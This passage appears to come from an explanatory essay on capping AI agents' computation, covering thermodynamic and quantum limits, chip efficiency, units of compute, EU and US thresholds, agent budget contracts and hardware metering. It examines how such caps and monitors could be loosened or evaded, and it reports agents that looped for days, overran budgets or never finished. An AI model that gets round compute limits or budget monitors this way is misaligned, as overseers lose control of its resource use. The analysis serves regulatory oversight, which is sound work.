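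The *Toffoli gate* avoids this loss. It keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again undoes the operation. Computers can perform any logical operation with Toffoli gates, but a long computation would fill the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would bring the cost back. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to clear them without erasing anything:

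1. Run the program with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate results to their starting values.

The machine is left with the input and the answer. This takes about twice as many steps as running the program once, and later versions of the method reduce the memory it needs.

A program that takes $10^{20}$ steps and erases one bit at each must give off at least 0.29 joules. A reversible version takes about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps. If the input and the answer have 1,000 bits each, erasing both afterwards gives off at least $6 \times 10^{-18}$ joules, so under Landauer's principle the machine could repeat the whole computation about $5 \times 10^{16}$ times for the same 0.29 joules. The principle therefore limits how many bits an agent can erase, but not how many steps it can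 take per erasure.

The gates still need energy to operate, but a machine can in principle recover it. Lloyd compares this to borrowing energy from a battery, using it to operate a gate, and returning it afterwards. In practice, friction and electrical resistance dissipate some of it. Bennett explains that in externally driven machines of this kind, the loss per step is proportional to the driving force and approaches zero as the machine slows down. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing known information, and the energy loss was much less than kT ln 2.

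A simple model shows what this means for an energy cap. Suppose the loss per step is a/τ, where τ is the time a step takes and a is a constant that depends on the hardware. If m chips share N steps equally and have t seconds to finish, each step can take mt/N seconds. The total loss is then $aN^2/(mt)$, so an energy cap of E joules allows

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{E\,m\,t}{a}}$$

steps. With 10,000 times as many chips, the agent gets 100 times as many steps from the same energy. There is no limit on N unless something also limits the number of chips or the time.

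Errors set a minimum on energy use, because a machine has to erase the record of each error it corrects. If one step in $10^{10}$ went wrong and each correction erased a single bit, a kilowatt-hour would allow at most about $10^{37}$ steps. That figure depends on the error rate, for which Landauer's principle sets no minimum.

Reversible chips exist, but so far they save little energy. The start-up Vaire Computing has built a test chip called Ice River, which uses reversible logic and changes its voltages gradually. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that in the company's own tests, the chip used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip for the same computations. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, the company's goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. Its chief technology officer told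 FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two such chips would match the speed of the original at half the power, as the model above predicts. A company with a power cap could therefore maintain its rate of computation by buying more chips and running each one more slowly.

### How fast a system with a given energy can change

The second result concerns speed. A quantum system's state is a combination of energy levels, and each level's contribution oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. Two states are *distinguishable* if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

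$$\frac{h}{4E}$$

seconds to reach a state distinguishable from its present one. Here h is Planck's constant.

The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the overlap between the state now and the state t seconds later. S is a complex number, and it is zero exactly when the two states are distinguishable. From the inequality $\cos x \geq 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$, which holds for every x from zero upwards, Margolus and Levitin derive

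$$\text{Re}(S) \geq 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\text{Im}(S).$$

When S is zero, both its real part Re(S) and its imaginary part Im(S) are zero. So 4Et/h must be at least 1.

The maximum rate is therefore 4E/h changes per second, which physicists often write as

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar},$$

with ħ = h/2π. A system can reach this rate by switching back and forth between two states. If it goes through a long sequence of different states, as a computer normally does, the maximum is half as high. By that measure, adding one joule to a computer can raise its speed by at most about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations per second.

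Lloyd used the theorem to work out the fastest possible one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have

$$E = mc^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{16} \text{ joules},$$

and the higher of the two rates gives about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit, $mc^2/h$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for a kilogram. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that other physicists have largely disputed his derivation, which relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

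Lloyd did not expect anyone to build his computer. With all its memory in use, it would reach about 600 million kelvin and resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in $10^{10}$ operations, removing the errors would take about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform around $10^{40}$ operations per second.

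These rates are too high to restrict an agent, and an electricity meter doesn't measure the energy they depend on. E is the energy a system contains, not the energy it uses, so an isolated system can keep changing at the same rate indefinitely without new energy. One joule kept inside a machine for a year would allow about $10^{41}$ changes, and a kilogram of any material contains the equivalent of 25 billion kilowatt-hours. To apply the theorem, an inspector would have to limit the machine's mass and running time, but even a microgram running for one second could go through more than $10^{41}$ states.

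### Jordan's objection

It is also unclear whether the theorem limits computation at all. It limits how fast a system can pass through distinguishable states, and many writers have assumed that each operation produces a new one. This is true of an ordinary computer, where changing a bit from 0 to 1 gives a state distinguishable from the old one. But Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed quantum computers that carry out any number of gates while passing through only a few distinguishable states.

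Jordan's design has a clock made of a row of quantum bits, or *qubits*, exactly one of which is 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates the computer has applied. Fixed interactions between the qubits move the 1 along the row, and each move applies the next gate. In quantum mechanics, the 1 can be spread along the row as a wave, without a definite position. Jordan makes the wave about as wide as the whole circuit.

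A wave a million positions wide hardly changes when it moves forward by one position. The computer's state becomes distinguishable from the earlier one only after the wave has moved by about its own width, and by then the computer has applied about a million gates. Jordan pads each end of the circuit with gates that do nothing, so the wave starts before the first real gate and finishes after the last. The whole computation passes through essentially three distinguishable states, however many real gates it has.

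In the basic version, a circuit of $G$ gates runs at a speed proportional to $1/G$, and its energy is proportional to $1/G^2$. The number of gates per second per unit of energy is therefore proportional to $G$. For example, this ratio is about a thousand times higher for a circuit of a million gates than for a circuit of a thousand. Because the ratio keeps growing with $G$, no constant like the one in Lloyd's formula can hold for all circuits.

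Jordan's computer is consistent with Margolus and Levitin's theorem, because it takes the required time to reach each distinguishable state. But a limit on how fast a computer can reach distinguishable states doesn't imply a limit on how fast it can perform operations. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) nevertheless reads the theorem as a limit on operations, and says that quantum computers reach this limit if E is the energy of the changing interactions that apply the gates. Jordan's interactions don't change with time, so they don't fit that description.

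Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely in our universe, but deriving a limit requires further assumptions. His designs need ever stronger interactions between qubits to run faster at a fixed energy, and he doesn't know whether a different design could avoid this. He also leaves open whether such computers could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

We could also assume a limit on how densely a machine can pack its qubits. If neighbouring qubits are 0.2 nanometres apart, about the spacing of atoms, light takes $7 \times 10^{-19}$ seconds to travel between them. The machine can then apply at most about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ gates per second to any one pair. A kilogram of matter has about $10^{25}$ nuclei, so with a qubit on each nucleus the total would be at most around $10^{43}$ gates per second. This limit depends on the number of qubits and their spacing, which rationing electricity would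 not change.

### What chips get from a kilowatt-hour

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Microsoft's *Maia 200*, an AI chip announced in 2026, performs about $10^{16}$ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and uses up to 750 watts. Dividing gives $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per joule, or

$$4.8 \times 10^{19}$$

per kilowatt-hour. NVIDIA gives figures for a whole 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. They work out to $5.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations per kilowatt-hour with 4-bit numbers, but only $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ with 16-bit numbers, which take more circuitry to multiply.

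Landauer's principle allows 26 million times as many bit erasures per kilowatt-hour as the Maia chip performs operations. But an operation involves many erasures. If an operation takes 30 erasures, the principle allows about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations per kilowatt-hour, almost a million times what the chip achieves.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap conventional chips could close. CMOS is the technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up two costs for a 4-bit operation:

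- *Switching transistors.* Reliable switching takes perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, or more, and an operation needs somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches.
- *Charging wires.* This cost is proportional to the length of the wires and to the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows for anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

Current leakage through idle transistors was negligible by comparison. Repeatedly sampling each quantity from its plausible range gave a typical maximum efficiency of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, about 350 times the Maia chip's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 70-fold or 1,800-fold.

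| Machine or limit | Number per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit operations | $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Maia 200 chip, 4-bit operations | $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for the best conventional chip, 4-bit operations | $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin, bit erasures | $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ |

The estimate excludes reversible, analog and optical chips, so it describes only one kind of hardware. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that the gains of conventional chips will slow soon, and that continued progress would then require reversible computing.

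The energy efficiency of AI hardware is still improving, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% a year for complete systems. At 40% a year, chips like Maia would reach the estimated maximum efficiency in about 17 years.

### What an energy cap guarantees

Suppose a regulator wants to hold a developer to Aguirre's proposed $10^{27}$ operations by rationing electricity. The Rubin data centre performs that many 4-bit operations in a little over eight days, using about 20 million kilowatt-hours. With the best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues think likely, the developer could perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations on the same amount of electricity. If the regulator knew only that the hardware erases at least one bit per step at room temperature, it could guarantee only that the machine performs no more than $2.5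 \times 10^{34}$ steps. The regulator would not need to trust the software to rely on this last limit, but the limit is 25 million times looser than the intended cap and is not guaranteed if the machine might be reversible.

To get a useful limit, the regulator therefore has to know which chips the developer has and measure them carefully. A chip's advertised speed and power don't show the most operations it can do per joule. The energy for charging wires depends on the square of the voltage, so running the chip more slowly at a 20% lower voltage would save about 36% of that energy. Special-purpose chips could also do more operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, because the H100 also has to handle control and many other kinds of work.

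An inspector who knows the chips could also calculate an upper limit on computation without an electricity meter, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and running time. A meter can still help, since unexpected power use may reveal undeclared machines and the readings can show how long the declared ones were idle. But the readings don't distinguish operations on one task from operations on another, and counting each task's operations directly raises separate problems.

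A fixed energy ration also allows more computation every year. If operations per joule grow 40% a year, the ration allows 5.4 times as many operations after five years. If algorithms also improved at the low rate of 1.6× a year, effective compute under the ration would rise about 56-fold over the same period.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so thirty years of learning and thinking use roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours, about what an American household uses in six months. A machine that was as efficient as the brain and started with equivalent information could run through almost 4,000 such thirty-year periods on 20 million kilowatt-hours.

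## How to define and count a unit of computation

Anyone who wants to cap an agent by directly counting its operations has to decide what one operation is and which operations belong to the agent.

Complexity theorists deliberately leave open how to define a unit of computation. They mostly prove results that hold up to constant factors, or even up to a polynomial, so that the choice of machine doesn't matter. A Turing machine with one tape may need about $T^2$ steps for what a machine with two tapes does in $T$, so a problem that takes polynomial time on one takes polynomial time on the other. But a cap is a specific number of steps, so the choice of machine does matter. If a computation takes $10^{20}$ steps on two tapes and $10^{40}$ on one, a cap of $10^{26}$ steps allows it only on the two-tape machine.

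The length of the numbers matters too. If a multiplication counts as one step however long the numbers are, repeated squaring starting from 2 produces a number with about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ binary digits after 67 steps. That is more digits than a one-tape Turing machine could write in $10^{20}$ steps. In 1974 Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon proved that a machine that can multiply in this way, and also combine numbers bit by bit, can solve every problem in PSPACE in a polynomial number of steps. A useful unit therefore has to limit how much one operation can do.

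### Candidate units

Floating-point operations meet this condition because the numbers have a fixed length, now usually between 4 and 64 bits. But a count of FLOP leaves out a lot of computation. Factoring an RSA number uses almost entirely whole-number arithmetic, so a FLOP count would include almost none of the 30 GPU-years used to factor RSA-896. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise lawmakers to refer simply to "operations", so that a law still applies if training moves to another kind of arithmetic.

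Engineers also count *multiply-accumulate operations*. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two FLOP. A cap of $10^{27}$ "operations" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies FLOP or multiply-accumulates.

US export rules for AI chips weight operations by *precision*, the number of bits in each number. A chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold in the 2023 rules. This weighting is only a rough measure of work. Schoolbook multiplication of two b-bit whole numbers takes about $b^2$ one-bit multiplications, so multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much work as multiplying 4-bit numbers, but the rules weight it only four times as heavily.

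Chip-hours are easy to audit, but the amount of computation in a chip-hour depends on the chip and how busy it is. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives examples with A100 chips at 300 trillion operations per second and H100 chips at 989 trillion, both busy half the time. On those figures, an H100 performs $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in an hour, more than three times as many as an A100.

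Tokens are the easiest unit for a language model's user to see, but a token count is a poor measure of computation unless we know the model. A token from a model that uses a trillion weights takes over 300 times as many operations as one from a model that uses 3 billion. A limit on elapsed time restricts how many steps an agent can take in sequence but not how many chips it can use at once.

A limit set in money allows more computation as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years on chips for machine learning. At that rate, $100 million buys about five times as many operations after five years. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used both operations and money. According to the California State Assembly, it would have covered a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations if that computation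 cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler put the price of $10^{26}$ operations at about $70 million, so the effective threshold would have been nearer $1.4 \times 10^{26}$, and it would have risen every year.

### One model at two precisions

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes a billion tokens, using two operations per weight per token. The operator can run it with 16-bit or 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's figures for its Rubin data centre imply that each chip performs about $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at 16 bits and $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ at 4 bits. The example assumes a hypothetical price of $5 per chip-hour.

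| Unit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $10^9$ | $10^9$ |
| FLOP | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Multiply-accumulate operations | $10^{20}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| FLOP × bit length | $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Chip-hours at full speed | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| Cost at $5 per chip-hour | $69 | $8 |

An operator who switches to 4-bit numbers gets the same number of tokens under a cap on FLOP, four times as many under a cap weighted by bit length, and almost nine times as many under a cap on chip-hours. If the 4-bit numbers are integers, a cap that counts only floating-point operations hardly restricts the model.

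Even these totals depend on how the hardware and software handle the weights. Chips that generate text often spend most of their time fetching weights from memory, in which case using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones reduces chip-hours by closer to a factor of four. Some programs store weights in 4 bits but convert them back to 16 before multiplying, so the total weighted by bit length doesn't change. The 4-bit version may also make more mistakes, which none of these units measures.

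### Estimating operations from the size of a model

Developers rarely count operations one by one. When a model processes a token, each weight multiplies one number and the result goes into a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on every weight and every intermediate value, and takes about twice as many operations again. A model with P weights trained on D tokens therefore takes about

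$$C \approx 6PD$$

operations to train and 2P for each token it generates. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so P should count only those. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, so setting P to 30 billion would make the total ten times too high. A looped model uses the same weights several times for one token, so counting them once would make the total too low.

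The formula 6PD also undercounts the computation in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes 2P operations per token, which 6PD leaves out. If developers discard most attempts, writing them all can take more computation than learning from the rest.

Long texts cause the largest errors when a model is running. A standard transformer with L layers, which represents each token by d numbers, has about $12Ld^2$ weights. To write the next token after n earlier ones, each layer compares the current position with every earlier one and adds up the results, which takes about 4d operations per earlier token. Attention therefore adds $4Lnd$ operations to the usual $2P = 24Ld^2$, and the ratio of the two is

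$$\frac{n}{6d}.$$

With d = 8,192 and a text of a million tokens, the ratio is about 20, so the true count is 21 times the estimate. Some newer models use forms of attention that need less compute. In training, the average token has half the text before it, so the ratio is n/(12d). The European Commission restricts 6PD to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. The Commission appears to have confused the number of parameters with d, because a model with a billion parameters would pass this test with inputs of up to 12 billion tokens.

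The Commission also accepts estimates from hardware. Multiply the number of chips N, the seconds of use L, the peak speed H and the share of that speed actually achieved U:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

The two methods can give different counts for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate values and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about 8PD operations instead of 6PD. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work and accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than $10^{25}$.

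### Which operations belong to the agent

An accurate count for one training run still leaves out work done elsewhere. Aguirre proposes a general rule for what to count in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. The *compute causal graph* of an output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. An earlier computation is included unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. If some of the input came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computations that produced that input, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

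*Training Compute* is the total computation in a neural network's computational graph. *Output Compute* is the total computation used to produce an output, including the network's training. Aguirre's speed cap limits how fast Output Compute grows from one output to the next.

The European Commission uses a narrower rule to assess whether a model poses "systemic risk". Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities but may leave out several kinds. The table shows how the two rules treat the hard cases. Aguirre doesn't discuss reward models, which score another model's answers during training, so the entry for them follows from his definition.

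| Computation | Keep the Future Human | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Counts, even for discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Counts, unless a person has changed it significantly | Doesn't count |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Training a separate reward model | Counts | Doesn't count |
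| Failed runs | Don't count if a person discards them | Don't count if only people learn from them |

Distillation makes the biggest difference to the count. Suppose a developer trains a large model with $10^{26}$ operations, has it write training data with another $10^{24}$, and trains a small model on that data with $5 \times 10^{24}$. Under the Commission's rule, the small model took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Under Aguirre's, which also includes training the large model, it took $1.06 \times 10^{26}$, almost 18 times as many.

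Aguirre's rule accounts for stored work better, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a new model trains on web text that includes unedited output from 30 earlier models, each trained separately with $10^{26}$ operations. Read literally, the rule gives the new model a total of $3 \times 10^{27}$, three times his cap, before its own training starts. The exception for failed runs is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether a program or a person chooses among the runs. If a program picks the best of ten trained models, the other nine belong in the graph, because a better score for any of them would have changed the choice. They don't count if a person makes the same choice from the same scores.

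When an agent calls a tool, the tool's computation counts under Aguirre's definition if its result could affect the answer. A calculator adds almost nothing to the total, but a web search could add the computation used to build the search engine's index, which no agent's operator could measure.

Stored results can make the totals differ greatly. Suppose the model with 100 billion weights reads a document of 100,000 tokens, and its operator saves the intermediate values to avoid rereading it. Ignoring attention, the reading takes $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and each question with 500 tokens of text and answer then takes only $10^{14}$. A meter on each question records $10^{14}$, but the causal graph for each answer contains $2.01 \times 10^{16}$ operations, excluding the model's training. After 1,000 questions the chips have performed $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, but adding up the graphs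 gives $2 \times 10^{19}$, because the sum counts the reading 1,000 times. A regulator has to state whether a cap limits the total behind each answer or the total that the chips perform.

### What current laws count

Existing laws use training computation as a threshold that triggers legal duties, not as a cap. A developer may train a model with any amount of computation if it meets those duties.

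Under the lower of the EU's two thresholds, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had proposed $10^{22}$. Providers of such models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. For this threshold, developers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so they leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data.

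The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have capabilities great enough to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It can also argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. All operations count equally, whatever their precision.

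California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to count compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It doesn't mention synthetic data or the larger models from which smaller ones are distilled. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

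The definition New York first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, and it applied to developers who had spent over $100 million on computation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops both tests. It copies California's threshold of $10^{26}$ and its list of what to include, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois uses the same threshold in a law that takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

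None of these laws counts the computation an agent uses while it runs. Their thresholds also differ, so a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is above the EU's higher threshold and below all three American ones.

### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training computation to decide which models regulators should examine. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the total before they start, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the data or the model. More computation also costs more money, so a high threshold spares small companies. Most importantly, models trained with more computation have tended to predict text better, and models that predict text better have tended to be more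 capable.

Heim and Koessler also warn that training computation is only a "very crude proxy for risk". It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, all imperfectly. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between computation and risk would be only about $0.8^3 = 0.51$. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well society can defend itself. They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, and choose safety measures based on tests of the model itself. Sara Hooker argues that such thresholds may soon be obsolete, but Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks this limited role.

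A compute threshold can tolerate some errors when it is only a first filter. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some unnecessary testing. If a dangerous model stays below it, the AI Act still lets regulators identify the model by other means. A cap meant to rule out some kind of reasoning can't tolerate such errors, because no later stage corrects them.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Since 2024, however, developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning for models that reason at length, and the EU, California and New York all count that computation. Heim and Koessler also noted that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation.

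Models have also grown past the thresholds. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a run above $10^{26}$ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed that number, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In Europe, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ within months. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, which would mean raising the threshold as models improve. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

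Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let developers reach a given capability with less computation. A regulator therefore has to raise the threshold to follow the leading models, but lower it to catch a fixed level of capability. SB 53 requires a state department to review California's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check, which are two of Heim and Koessler's criteria.

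### Budgets for running agents

A company that runs agents needs units that it can measure every few seconds. Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan's system for halting agents that exhaust a budget, uses several. A contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required outputs, the skills the agent may use, resource limits, time limits, criteria for success and conditions for stopping. The resource limits can cover tokens, calls to the model, web searches, processor time and money. Limiting processor time is useful for tools, whose computation a token count misses. The system was designed with failures in mind like one in 2025, when two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

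An agent can also hire others under subcontracts. If its own budget is B, the budgets $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that it hands out must satisfy

$$b_1 + b_2 + \cdots \leq B.$$

If this holds at every level and every agent stays within its own budget, the whole group stays within the first budget, however many agents there are. Ye and Tan state this as a rule that the system enforces. The rule limits consumption but doesn't show which tasks the agents can do.

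The second condition is harder to meet, because an agent can overrun its budget during its last call. If k agents can each overrun by one call of up to m tokens, a group with a total budget of B tokens could use up to B + km. For 100 agents and calls of 20,000 tokens, the excess could reach 2 million tokens. An operator can avoid this by setting a maximum length for each reply and refusing any call that might exceed the remaining budget.

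In the main test of the rule, a researcher agent, an analyst agent and a writer agent worked on 50 topics, and Ye and Tan report no violations. But one agent in this experiment consumed 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, so the reported result applies to how the system divided the budgets and not to how much the agents used.

Another experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles in three modes. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with light reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. The moderate mode used about 1,500 reasoning tokens per puzzle. However, 26% of attempts ran out of time in the 30-second mode, against 10% in the 90-second mode. If all of those counted as failures, the model finished with a wrong answer on only 4% of puzzles in both modes, and the whole difference between them came from the time limits rather than the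 extra reasoning.

In a smaller test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with explicit quality targets and a limit on revisions used 23% fewer tokens for work of similar quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. These experiments show that a monitor can stop runaway agents with little overhead. But the experiments used small budgets and models from Google's fast, inexpensive Flash series, so they don't show how much a budget would restrict a stronger agent.

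### What hardware could measure

Software monitors like this one depend on the honesty of whoever runs them, but meters in the chips could give outsiders their own evidence. Keep the Future Human describes an example implementation in which developers register any training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the owners of AI hardware report how much computation it performs. Clusters that can exceed $10^{18}$ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100 chips) also need regular permission from a remote controller that receives their readings. In a later stage, the hardware reports directly to an international agency.

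A single cluster just below that line would need about 116 days at full speed to perform $10^{25}$ operations, and 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of $10^{27}$. Small clusters can therefore be exempted with little risk that any one of them will reach the cap, but many working on the same model could reach it much sooner.

An upper limit on operations is the simplest thing an inspector could verify. Suppose reliable records show that a company had 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ 16-bit operations. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the limit at any precision that AI training normally uses is about $5 \times 10^{25}$. The inspector can conclude, without seeing the company's data or model, that the company didn't complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations on those chips in that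 month. Counters inside the chips could replace this limit with a count of the operations actually performed at each precision.

Matching the operations to an agent takes more information. A chip that serves a language model usually processes many users' requests together, so its counter records only their combined total. The operator's logs can divide that total among the users, and an inspector can check the logs against the counter. If the logs list $10^{12}$ tokens for a model with 100 billion weights, the chips should have performed about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The inspector would need an explanation for a reading of $3 \times 10^{23}$, but long texts alone could account for the excess, because they require extra operations for attention.

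Counter readings also don't show whether a batch of synthetic data went into the final model or whether a person or a program discarded a failed run. For a model trained at several sites, an inspector would have to combine the readings with the developer's records of data and weights, then use a rule like Aguirre's or the Commission's to decide which operations to include.
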